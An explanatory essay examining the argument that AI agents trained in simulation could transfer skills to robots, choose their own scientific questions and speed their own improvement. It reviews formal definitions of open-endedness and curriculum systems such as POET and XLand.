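# From Simulated Training to Autonomous Research: Can AI Systems Make Open-Ended Scientific Discoveries?

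## The four-step argument and the terms it uses

Open-ended scientific discovery by artificial intelligence (AI) means research in which an AI system decides what to investigate as well as how to investigate it. Scientists already use AI on questions they have set themselves. Some researchers expect AI systems to go much further: to pick up broad abilities by practising in simulated worlds, carry those abilities into laboratories, pursue scientific questions of their own, and use what they find to improve AI itself. The argument has four steps:

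1. AI agents can learn general skills in simulation.
2. Those skills transfer to physical robots.
3. Agents with such skills can move from solving assigned tasks to choosing and answering new questions.
4. The research they do speeds up their own improvement.

Proponents of this argument emphasize different steps. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune proposed an algorithm that would produce general AI inside simulated worlds. In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI agents will soon learn mostly from their own actions and less from human writing. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build such agents.

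### A robot arm learns to pipette

The argument uses a few terms from machine learning, which one imaginary example can illustrate. Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to pipette, drawing 50 microlitres of liquid from a tube and releasing it into one well of a plastic plate. An engineer could write out every movement by hand, or use machine learning, in which a program finds the movements itself.

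That program is the agent. Many times a second, it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angle of each joint, and picks an action, such as a small turn of the wrist. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called weights. If the weights start out random, the arm moves erratically at first.

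The reward is a number that scores what happened. The engineer might give the agent +1 when the right volume lands in the right well, −1 for a spill and 0 at all other times. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward. In a news article about Silver's company, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, compared the method to operant conditioning in psychology, where an animal repeats what earned it a treat. In the usual mathematical form, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

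r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum matters because most useful movements bring no immediate reward. For example, lowering the tip into the tube brings no reward until the liquid reaches the well some seconds later.

A real arm that moved at random would snap tips and flood plates, and somebody would have to clean up after each attempt. Engineers therefore often train the policy in a simulator, a program that computes what the agent would observe after each action. Thousands of simulated arms can practise at once, and their spills do no damage. But a simulator includes only what its makers put into it. If they leave out the droplets that cling to the outside of a tip, the agent never learns to wipe them off. A world model also predicts the results of actions, but it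 learns to do so from data.

A foundation model is a large model that developers first train on broad human data, such as text and images, and then adapt to particular tasks. A robot arm that runs on a foundation model may be able to connect the words "third well in the top row" with a place on the plate from the start, but it still has to learn how liquid behaves in a narrow plastic tip.

The example also suggests how far apart the four steps are. An arm that pipettes well in the simulator has one skill, while the first step concerns general skills, so the same agent should also be able to use a centrifuge or open an unfamiliar bottle cap. The second step requires it to do all this on a real bench. For the third, the agent would have to decide that some enzyme's behaviour in the cold deserves an experiment, design the experiment and interpret the result. The reward for pipetting a correct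 volume doesn't depend on whether the experiment was worth running. The fourth step requires findings that lead to better learning algorithms, chips or training data.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wrote that most AI researchers look for single building blocks of intelligence and assume that someone will later combine them into one machine. He called this the manual path and doubted that combining them would be easy. His alternative, the AI-generating algorithm, would learn as much as possible automatically. It would search for the structure of the neural network, learn the learning algorithm itself, and generate the environments in which agents train. He considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

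Clune gave two main reasons to think his approach could work. Learned systems have repeatedly overtaken hand-built ones, as happened in computer vision from about 2012. Evolution, a simple process with no plan, has also already produced human intelligence. However, evolution had a planet and an enormous amount of time. Clune accepted that the computing power might not exist yet, but he predicted that researchers could work out what role environments played in evolution and so save orders of magnitude of computation. He thought, with "high uncertainty", that his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first.

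All four steps appear in Clune's paper, though he did not set them out as a chain. He called the approach "a bet on learning in simulated worlds". He argued that a general AI would learn from few examples, so its makers could put it in a robot and let it learn to move about in the physical world, with no special technique for the transfer from simulation. It would also speed up science, including AI research. Because both results follow, for Clune, from the generality of what the simulation produces, the argument depends almost entirely on the first step.

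The working systems he could cite in 2019 were small. In one, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an algorithm kept altering obstacle courses for a simulated robot and retained a new course only if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the current agents. This produced a curriculum (an order of training tasks) that nobody designed by hand. But the algorithm could vary only hills, gaps and stumps, so it could never produce a door, a game of chess or a mathematics problem. In another system, a neural network generated artificial training data from which a second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than from the real images.

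Clune acknowledged that he had not settled what reward should guide the program that invents the environments. He also raised an objection that applies to much of the evidence people cite for the first step. Agents had become very strong at games through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. But he wrote that no amount of self-play in Go would produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science, because the world in which it practises never changes.

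### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Silver is known for two game-playing programs he worked on at DeepMind. AlphaGo defeated the world's best Go player, and AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Sutton is a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In their essay, Silver and Sutton argued that training on human data is running into limits because the supply of good text is finite and no text contains a discovery that nobody has made. They wanted agents to produce their own data by acting, since this data can improve as the agent improves.

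Two of their ideas recur throughout the debate. A *stream of experience* is a long, continuous period of acting and observing, in place of short conversations after which the system retains little or nothing. An agent in such a stream could pursue a goal for months and adapt as it went. A *grounded reward* is a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. Developers of language models have usually relied instead on human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. In the pipetting laboratory, an expert who watches the arm and marks its technique acts as a human rater, while a balance that weighs the liquid in the well gives a grounded reward. This matters because an agent that depends on the expert cannot discover a better technique that the expert dislikes.

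Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, in which a computer can check every line of a proof. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program to check its attempts. They say it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that an agent can get well beyond its human examples by practice, but it has no bearing on robots, because a formal proof is the same object inside and outside the computer, while simulated liquid only resembles real liquid.

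Silver and Sutton are less confident in simulation than the four-step argument requires. They wrote that agents from the years of Go and video games "did not leap the gap between simulation" and reality. They meant the gap between closed problems with one precise reward and open-ended problems with many vague ones, as well as the physical gap. They expect agents to cross it by acting in the real world, for instance by operating a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

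In Silver and Sutton's essay, a science agent designs and runs experiments but doesn't choose its own questions; a person supplies the goal. They sketch a reward function, itself a neural network, that would turn a user's broad wish into a combination of measurable signals. For example, "improve my fitness" might become heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For an agent searching for a stronger material, the signal might be tensile strength. Such an agent could find something no chemist has seen, but it would still be pursuing a goal that a person chose.

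Silver and Sutton suggest that the time needed for physical experience may slow AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. Such delays would slow research on learning algorithms less, because most of it takes place on computers.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company has made the boldest version of the claim but has not yet demonstrated it. According to Companies House records that Kahn examined, the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, after he left Google DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest first funding round by a European start-up. By September six more people had joined with the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading human players at the video game StarCraft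 II.

Ineffable Intelligence's stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover everything through its own experience, from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. The system is meant to learn in simulation, "in a world built to teach it", without pre-training or imitating people. Sequoia co-led the company's funding and has a financial interest in its success.

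No published result supports it yet. When Ineffable signed a computing deal with Google Cloud in June, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described a company "with grand ambitions and no product". The forecasting firm FutureSearch looked for public output later that summer, and its *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* reports no papers, benchmarks, demonstrations or timeline. The firm's median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from February 2027 to June 2030. It gives a 33 per cent chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments and a 5 per cent chance that it will come from robotics. These are one firm's judgements, but they suggest that even a success at Ineffable would, for some years, be a success at learning in simulation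 and would leave the other three steps no better supported.

Silver's record explains why investors paid so much. His teams' published results with AlphaGo and AlphaZero are remarkable, but those were different systems, built at another company to play board games.

### Simulation alone, or a foundation model first

The essay and the company differ on how an agent should start learning. Sequoia's account of the superlearner describes learning from simulated experience alone. The pipetting agent would start with random weights and learn for itself what a tube is, what gravity does and which movements lead to rewards. AlphaZero learned its games this way. The alternative is to start with a foundation model, which already contains a large stock of human knowledge, and refine that knowledge through trial and error in simulation. AlphaProof took this approach. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI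 depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as a pre-trained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. In their essay, Silver and Sutton hope to combine the breadth of models trained on human data with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery.

The case for training in simulation alone is that human knowledge includes human mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from people of a thousand years ago and so explained physical events in theistic terms. They say that an agent without contact with the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". AlphaZero learned without examples of human play, and it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

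An agent that starts blank knows nothing about what its simulated world leaves out. This hardly matters in a game, where the rules are the whole world, but it matters a great deal in science, because a question is new only in relation to what scientists already know. An agent that has never read the literature cannot tell a new question from one settled decades ago. It would first have to read the literature or rediscover a good deal of it. A foundation model starts with much of that knowledge. Its weakness is in the practice that follows, which works best where a program can check the answer. When the essay appeared, The Decoder named generalisation as perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning outside games and certain kinds of mathematics, especially on problems with no clear right or wrong answer.

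The boundary between the two is slightly blurred. Clune suggested giving the program that generates environments access to the internet, so that it could set tasks from textbooks or from videos of people at work. Human knowledge would then enter through the tasks rather than through the agent's initial weights. Which way a system learned still matters when judging a striking result. AlphaProof, for example, is weak support for Ineffable's plan because it began with a language model and human proofs.

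### When evidence for one step supports the next

The four steps form a chain, and the probability of a chain is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If each of the four factors were 80 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, their product would be about 41 per cent. Estimating these conditional probabilities is harder than multiplying them. The second factor, for example, depends on how well skills transfer to robots for an agent that learned general skills in simulation. A robot that walks well after simulated training shows that transfer is possible for walking, but not that an agent with general skills would keep them at a laboratory bench.

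Evidence that one system can take one step supports the whole argument only if the same kind of system can take the next step. Two systems are of the same kind here if they learn in the same way and from the same sort of reward, and if people do not add an essential new part between the steps. AlphaZero is therefore not evidence about laboratory work, because it can act only on a game board.

A defender of the argument can answer that engineers don't need a single system, since they could use a language model to choose the questions and a controller trained in simulation to move the arm. Such a machine may well be built this way, but the evidence then has to come from the combined machine. As Clune argued in his criticism of the manual path, a component that works well with some components may fail with others, so separate successes don't show that the combination will work.

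An agent might also skip part of the chain, because much AI research needs computers but no robots. It could go directly from simulated practice to research on learning algorithms. The claim about self-improvement could still be true even if skills failed to transfer to physical machines. For the same reason, an AI system's success in speeding up AI research would be almost no evidence about whether skills from simulation work in a physical laboratory.

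## What makes a process open-ended

In the third step of the argument, agents move from assigned tasks to new questions. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things. The term was common in artificial life, a field that simulates evolution in software, long before most AI researchers used it. Artificial life researchers wanted to know why evolution on Earth keeps producing new kinds of organism while most simulations settle into a fixed state or a repeating cycle.

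*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes a definition of open-endedness that many later AI papers adopt or dispute. It also argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended.

### Novelty and learnability

Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a particular observer if and only if the things it produces are both novel and learnable for that observer. The definition uses four terms:

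- The *system* is anything that produces a sequence of items, such as a laboratory, a training algorithm or biological evolution.
- The *artifacts* are the items, such as papers, policies or organisms.
- The *observer* studies the artifacts so far and uses a statistical model to predict later ones.
- The *loss*, written ℓ(t, T), measures how badly the observer predicts artifact number T after seeing only the first t artifacts.

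The formulas compare expected losses, written E[ℓ], which average over any randomness in what the system produces. The novelty condition is:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose the observer stops learning at some moment. For any artifact produced after that, a later one will be harder for it to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics much harder still.

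The learnability condition is:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The more earlier artifacts an observer has seen, the better it predicts any future artifact. For example, a student who has read a laboratory's previous papers can better guess what the next one will contain.

The two conditions are compatible because novelty is about how early and late artifacts differ for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed, while learnability is about how a less informed and a better informed observer differ on the same artifact. Hughes and colleagues also express the conditions in terms of compression. Later artifacts take more bits to describe, but an observer who has seen more of the history can describe any given artifact in fewer bits.

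### The noisy television

The standard test case is a television that shows random static. It comes from research on curiosity, where an agent that earns reward for being surprised may never stop watching. The table compares the static with two other sequences, using invented losses. The three numbers in each cell are the expected losses on artifacts 40, 50 and 60.

| Sequence | After seeing 10 artifacts | After seeing 30 artifacts | Novel? | Learnable? |
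|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 8.4, 8.4, 8.4 | 8.1, 8.1, 8.1 | No | Yes |
| Television switched to random channels | 6, 5, 9 | 6, 5, 9 | Yes | No |
| Connected discoveries | 5, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 6 | Yes | Yes |

For pure noise, the observer gradually learns that every brightness is equally likely, so its loss falls from 8.4 towards a floor. Frame 60 is no harder to predict than frame 40, so the noise is not novel. Once the observer's model is perfect, the remaining error is pure chance and the loss stops falling, so the noise fails both conditions.

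On the second television, somebody keeps switching to a channel with an arbitrary new pattern. The loss dips to 5 at artifact 50, but the sequence is still novel because novelty requires only that some later artifact be harder to predict. The sequence is not learnable, because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. In the series of discoveries, later findings are harder to predict from the same starting point, and knowing the earlier findings makes all of them easier to predict.

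Losses on three artifacts can illustrate the conditions but cannot prove that a real system meets them, because the formulas cover all future times. The novelty formula also sets no minimum size for an increase, so losses of 5.9, 5.99, 5.999 and so on would satisfy it forever, even though the observer would soon notice hardly any difference.

### AlphaGo, AdA and a reader of Wikipedia

Because no observer can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues distinguish finite from infinite open-endedness. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over every time horizon.

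AlphaGo is their first example of an open-ended system. The artifacts are the successive policies it produced during training. Those policies beat the best human players with moves that professionals would rarely choose. People who studied AlphaGo's play did better against it, but it went on to find policies that could beat even someone who had learned from the earlier ones. AlphaGo was therefore both novel and learnable to human players.

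The best-known example of AlphaGo's novelty is move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), Hughes contrasted this move with the noisy television in a 2025 talk because the move changed the theory of Go, while static is new but useless. However, one surprising move would not be enough to meet the formal definition, which concerns a whole sequence of artifacts.

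AlphaGo's open-endedness is narrow. The rules of Go made the search manageable, but, as Clune argued, self-play within those rules does not lead to science. Whether AlphaGo is open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in its policies, and an average player would eventually stop learning from them because the style becomes too strange to imitate. Open-endedness also does not guarantee that a system explores everything. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that even amateurs can learn.

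AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a very large set of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, was open-ended for about a month. A human watching it train would have seen it gain new abilities in an order that made some sense. Then the novelty began to level off, because the tasks were not rich enough and the neural network was too small. Hughes and colleagues thought that with ten times more computation, AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. They expected that POET, the system that kept altering obstacle courses, would also stop being open-ended once its agents could solve every possible terrain.

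A person who reads ever harder articles from one saved copy of Wikipedia may also find the sequence open-ended for a while, even though the copy contains only what people already know. Each subject helps the reader understand the next, and more surprising articles remain. Eventually the reader's memory fills up, and learnability fails because having read more articles no longer helps. For example, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. If the reader sticks to a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails instead, once the reader has understood every article.

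The paper uses the foundation models of 2024, which developers trained on fixed datasets, as its example of systems that are not open-ended. An observer that could model such a dataset would eventually find nothing new in the output except random variation, as with the noisy television. People may see endless novelty in a language model only because they can't remember that much text.

Hughes and colleagues noted two ways around this negative conclusion. Developers retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions, and a model can combine ideas within its context if something outside it checks the results. The conclusion therefore applies to a model that developers train once and then sample from, but not necessarily to a system that pairs a model with experiments or a verifier.

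### Two earlier definitions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, looked for the causes of open-endedness. They took it to mean the continual production of novelty and proposed four conditions that any evolving world would need:

- Individuals may reproduce only if they meet some minimal criterion, which must not be trivial. On Earth they have to grow a working reproductive system.
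- New individuals create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
- Individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- The size and complexity of individuals have no limit in principle.

To test these conditions, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature can reproduce only if it finds a place to plant itself where the colours match its own. It then becomes part of the scenery, so a new colour creates new places for later creatures to plant themselves. When the researchers removed one of the four conditions, evolution stagnated. This result supports the need for that condition only in Chromaria, and Soros and Stanley left open whether all four are sufficient.

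Their list contains no fitness score that ranks individuals against each other. They argued that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, so a ranking may eliminate the ancestors of something important. Hughes and colleagues regard their own two conditions as generalising this list to systems without evolution, but an engineer can learn much less from their definition about what to build, because it describes only the output.

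Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, defined open-endedness more simply. A process is open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, but none of them need be interesting. For an undemanding observer, an agent whose goal is to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on would qualify, as would one that aims at higher and higher speeds but never passes a fixed limit. They suggested a stricter observer, or a process that invents new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

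Hughes and colleagues define "new" more precisely, which excludes some trivial cases. An observer who understands counting can predict every later number, so counting is not novel. Noise is not novel either, although no two frames of static are the same. But the definition only partly excludes the example of speeds that approach a limit, because the novelty formula allows increases that shrink towards zero.

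Sigaud and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can confirm open-endedness in a finite time. They proposed counting an agent's new goals over its life and extrapolating the curve. Extrapolation is risky, though. A curve from AdA's first weeks, for example, would have given no sign of the later plateau. A claim of finite open-endedness avoids this problem but does not cover what happens after the horizon.

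### What the definition leaves out

The formulas don't require results to be true. Suppose a laboratory publishes a long series of fabricated papers about an imaginary enzyme, each building on the last and introducing a stranger mechanism. A student who reads them all is repeatedly surprised and gets better at predicting the next one, so the series can pass both tests. The loss measures how well the student predicts the papers, not whether the papers are accurate.

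Hughes and colleagues do not directly address this case, but they write that a superhuman system would have to create, refute and refine its knowledge "in interaction with a source of evidence". They take the scientific method as their model. The system they recommend building therefore includes a source of evidence, but a system without one can still meet their definition.

The definition also measures novelty to an observer, not to a field of research, as the Wikipedia reader showed. The authors reply that the choice of observer is explicit, so a claim becomes objective and measurable once the observer is fixed. One could choose an observer who has read the entire literature. The authors also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours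 simple ones, but they leave this as an open question.

The person who claims that a system is open-ended usually also chooses the observer. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, argues that its training method meets the definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which adopts the definition, acknowledges that observers can judge novelty differently. Calling a system "open-ended" therefore means little without specifying the artifacts, the observer and the loss.

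Hughes and colleagues intend the loss to determine what counts as interesting. In their example, a research student ignores a paper's font and tries to predict its method, so the method is what counts as interesting. But a typographer could choose a loss that measures only fonts, and a laboratory would then be open-ended if its typography kept getting more inventive. They require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, which prevents the observer from tailoring the loss to the system but doesn't ensure that the loss is a good choice.

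Fixing the loss in advance causes a further problem for science, because major discoveries can change what is worth measuring. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a fixed evaluator cannot score things it was never designed to represent. Before anyone had the concept of a gene, an observer of heredity might have tried to predict the colour and height of plants. A loss based on those predictions would measure how much the concept improved them, but not the value of the questions it later made possible.

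The authors address worries about interest and value mainly by appealing to human observers. They call humans the pre-eminent class of observers because people want artifacts that are valuable to people. Experimenters could ask humans how well they can predict a system, use language models as substitute judges, or train a model to make the predictions. Human observers also matter for safety, because people can't supervise a system if they can't understand what it makes. Such a system is also no longer open-ended for humans.

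Even so, the authors accept that a system working across all of mathematics or all proteins might keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They treat steering it towards useful results as an unsolved problem. A system can therefore meet their definition without producing anything useful, even when the observers are human.

People who see only a program's output can also give the program too much credit for its novelty. Cao and Yang recall the Automated Mathematician, an early program by Douglas Lenat that appeared to invent mathematical concepts. Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language he used, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics.

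In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything. They propose counting only useful information. They define the bit-equivalent of an average reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

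Suppose a machine has eight levers, each of which pays a fixed but unknown amount between 0 and 1. If the machine shows each payment to unlimited precision, a single pull reveals infinitely many digits and so, in the mathematical sense, infinite information. But identifying the best of eight levers takes only three bits. An agent cannot use more than those three bits to increase its earnings, however long it studies the machine, so the machine is not open-ended. By contrast, in a constructed environment with endlessly many features, most of them harmful, an agent can keep improving, provided it keeps increasing the number of features it considers.

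This definition solves the problem of useless learning by assuming a reward. Zhu and Van Roy have worked it out only for bandits, simple environments in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. It applies naturally to a task with a known score, but a scientist deciding which question matters has no such reward to go by.

Finally, the learnability condition is too strict for any real laboratory. It requires each new artifact to improve the observer's expected prediction of all later ones, so one misleading paper could violate it. Hughes and colleagues recognise this and offer a weaker version that allows the observer's prediction loss to rise, as long as this is unlikely.

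### Does superhuman intelligence require open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential to artificial superhuman intelligence. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. Individuals and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A superhuman AI must therefore be capable of open-ended invention.
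4. Training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce this ability.
5. The fastest route is therefore to combine foundation models with algorithms that keep generating and testing new artifacts.

The conclusion about invention follows only if the definition of superhuman AI includes invention among its tasks. Many people would call a machine superhuman if it beat everyone at medical diagnosis, translation, bridge design and a thousand other existing tasks, even if it then never learned anything more. A defender can fairly reply that this machine falls short because it remains worse than human scientists at finding new things, but that makes the conclusion true largely by definition. The reply also does not show that invention must be endless, since a machine could surpass human science by being open-ended for longer than human science has been.

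If a superhuman system produced results that no human could follow, it would not be learnable for humans, and so it would not be open-ended for them. One could choose a more capable observer than a human, but then open-endedness for humans is no longer essential to superhuman intelligence. The paper argues on grounds of safety and usefulness that humans should be able to follow the results. Those are good reasons to want a system that humans can follow, but they do not show that every superhuman system would be one.

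The claim about fixed datasets is a forecast. Hughes and colleagues concede that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because people rarely record how ideas develop and an inventive system has to respond to what it has already produced. Cao and Yang similarly observe that training text mostly shows people using established concepts and seldom inventing new ones.

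Cao and Yang also report a formal result by Avestimehr and colleagues, which shows that if retraining never widens the set of outputs a system can generate, the system cannot discover anything valid outside its initial set. The result gives the forecast some support, but how much it matters in practice depends on how one treats outputs that are possible but so improbable that the system would never produce them.

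In 2024 Hughes and colleagues believed that only a few steps might remain before foundation models became open-ended. They were optimistic partly because they thought these models had absorbed human judgements of what is interesting, which earlier open-ended algorithms lacked. But *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), a study that replaced the human users of a picture-breeding website with AI models, still described credible artificial open-endedness as an unsolved problem.

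Cao and Yang reached a similar assessment in July 2026. They rank systems from level 0 to level 3 by how far each supplies its own concepts and standards of success. They place program-searching systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve at level 1, because people supply both. They place AI co-scientists and autonomous laboratory agents at level 2, and consider no current system a clear example of level 3.

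### Truth, novelty to the field and significance

Open-ended scientific discovery needs a continuing process whose results are true, new and important. A system that finds one such result and then stops has made a discovery but is not open-ended. An open-ended system can also fail to discover anything, as the fabricated enzyme papers showed.

The results must be true, or at least well supported by evidence. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test for AI research agents, defines a scientific discovery as a claim that comes from data, that others can test independently, and that adds a judgement about the things under study. Suppose an agent in the pipetting laboratory claims that an enzyme stays active near freezing. Other people should be able to check the measurements, and reasonable changes in the analysis should not reverse the result. The agent should also have tested rival explanations, such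 as a contaminated sample. A finding that the enzyme does not work in the cold would also count, even if everyone expected it and a measure of surprise gave it little credit.

The results must also be new to the field. If another laboratory published the enzyme's behaviour in 1987, the agent has made a rediscovery, even if it surprises observers. *TruthInsightBench* requires a claim to add knowledge beyond prior work. Results that were new to an observer who had read all the relevant literature would nearly meet this requirement, but the observer would still need to distinguish a new finding from a new way of writing up an old one.

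Significance is the hardest condition to assess. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that reframing a scientific question is often as important as solving it, so a system needs some ability to judge which questions are worth the effort. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a system which pursues only immediate expected impact may reject the strange, improbable path that leads to a major discovery. Surprise is also a poor measure of impact. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated society of language-model agents, most artifacts were not very novel, but a few became influential because other agents kept reusing and extending them.

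Cao and Yang propose a test of significance for new concepts that also depends on reuse. A concept should shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its definition, and it should make some previously unsolvable problems solvable. A 50-bit definition that shortens the solutions to eight problems by 10 bits each meets the first condition, because it saves 80 bits. Nobody can do this calculation until the problems exist. Much of the value of concepts such as entropy and the gene came from theories, experiments and technologies that people developed only after they had the concept.

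## What agents learn in simulation

To acquire general skills in simulation, an agent has to practise many tasks, far more than engineers could write by hand. A computer can generate tasks at random, but most of them are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn anything from. Researchers therefore automate the curriculum with a loop:

1. Generate a large number of candidate tasks.
2. Estimate which of them the current agent could learn from.
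3. Train the agent on those tasks.
4. Go back to the start, because a better agent needs different tasks.

### Choosing the next task

The second step is the hard one. Many algorithms try to measure an agent's regret on a task:

regret = best achievable score − the agent's current score

Suppose the pipetting agent from the earlier example has three tasks. It scores 98 out of a possible 100 at filling one well, and 40 out of a possible 95 at filling a whole row without dripping. It scores 0 at drawing liquid from an empty tube, which is the best possible score for that task. The regrets are 2, 55 and 0, so the agent should practise filling the row. An algorithm that chose tasks by failure alone would keep assigning the empty tube, even though the agent can't improve at it.

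Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly generated task, so the algorithm has to estimate regret indirectly, commonly from the error in the agent's own predictions of reward. This estimate also helps the algorithm postpone tasks that are still too hard to learn from. For example, a beginner has very high regret on a twelve-step laboratory protocol, but it would never reach the reward by chance and so would learn nothing. Because it predicts no reward and gets none, its prediction error is small, and the algorithm leaves the protocol for later.

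Prioritised level replay uses such estimates. The algorithm keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Some of the time, the agent trains on a task from the archive. The rest of the time, the algorithm tries a new random task, and if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, it replaces that task. Once the agent masters a task, its errors on that task shrink and the task eventually drops out of the archive.

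### POET: courses and walkers that evolve together

Prioritised replay draws new tasks from the same source throughout training. POET, the obstacle-course system that Clune cited, creates each new task by altering a copy of an earlier one, so the tasks and the agents evolve together.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) began with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground, controlled by a small neural network with random weights. The walker earned points for moving forward and lost 100 for falling. It solved a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

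Once a walker scored 200 on its course, the program could create new courses from that one by changing some of the numbers that described it, such as the width of the gaps. It tested the walker on each new course, rejected any on which the walker scored below 50 or above 300, and gave priority to the most unusual of the rest. Meanwhile, every walker kept training on its own course. At regular intervals, the program also tested each walker on all the other courses. If a walker did better on another course than that course's own walker, it replaced that walker.

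These transfers sometimes helped in ways nobody would have planned. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. The program then created a new version of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. The program later moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it learned a faster gait and scored 349. The kneeling walker, given the same amount of training, reached only 309.

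Wang and colleagues compared POET with simpler methods. When they trained new walkers directly on three of the difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling was penalized more than standing still. A second method started walkers on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards a chosen course, using as much computation as POET had. It often succeeded on the easier courses but fell well short on the harder ones.

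Both comparisons give POET an advantage, because the researchers picked the targets from courses it had already solved. They accept that POET is not guaranteed to solve a course chosen in advance. In a third comparison, which is less open to this objection, they measured how well POET covered a random sample of possible courses with and without transfer. Without transfer, POET covered significantly less of the sample and solved no course in the hardest class. In each run of the full version, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a resident succeeded.

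This is good evidence that the best preparation for a hard task may be a task that doesn't resemble it. It is weaker evidence about general skill, because POET produces specialists, each trained for its own course, and every course is a setting of the same few numbers. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original had not settled how to balance creativity with optimisation. It replaced those numbers with a small neural network that draws the terrain, which allowed much more intricate landscapes, but the task was still to walk across them.

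### AdA and the XLand tasks

DeepMind tried to train one agent, AdA, for a whole family of tasks. It trained AdA in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a world (the terrain and the objects in it) with a game (a goal for each player) and sometimes other players. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and receives reward only when its goal is met.

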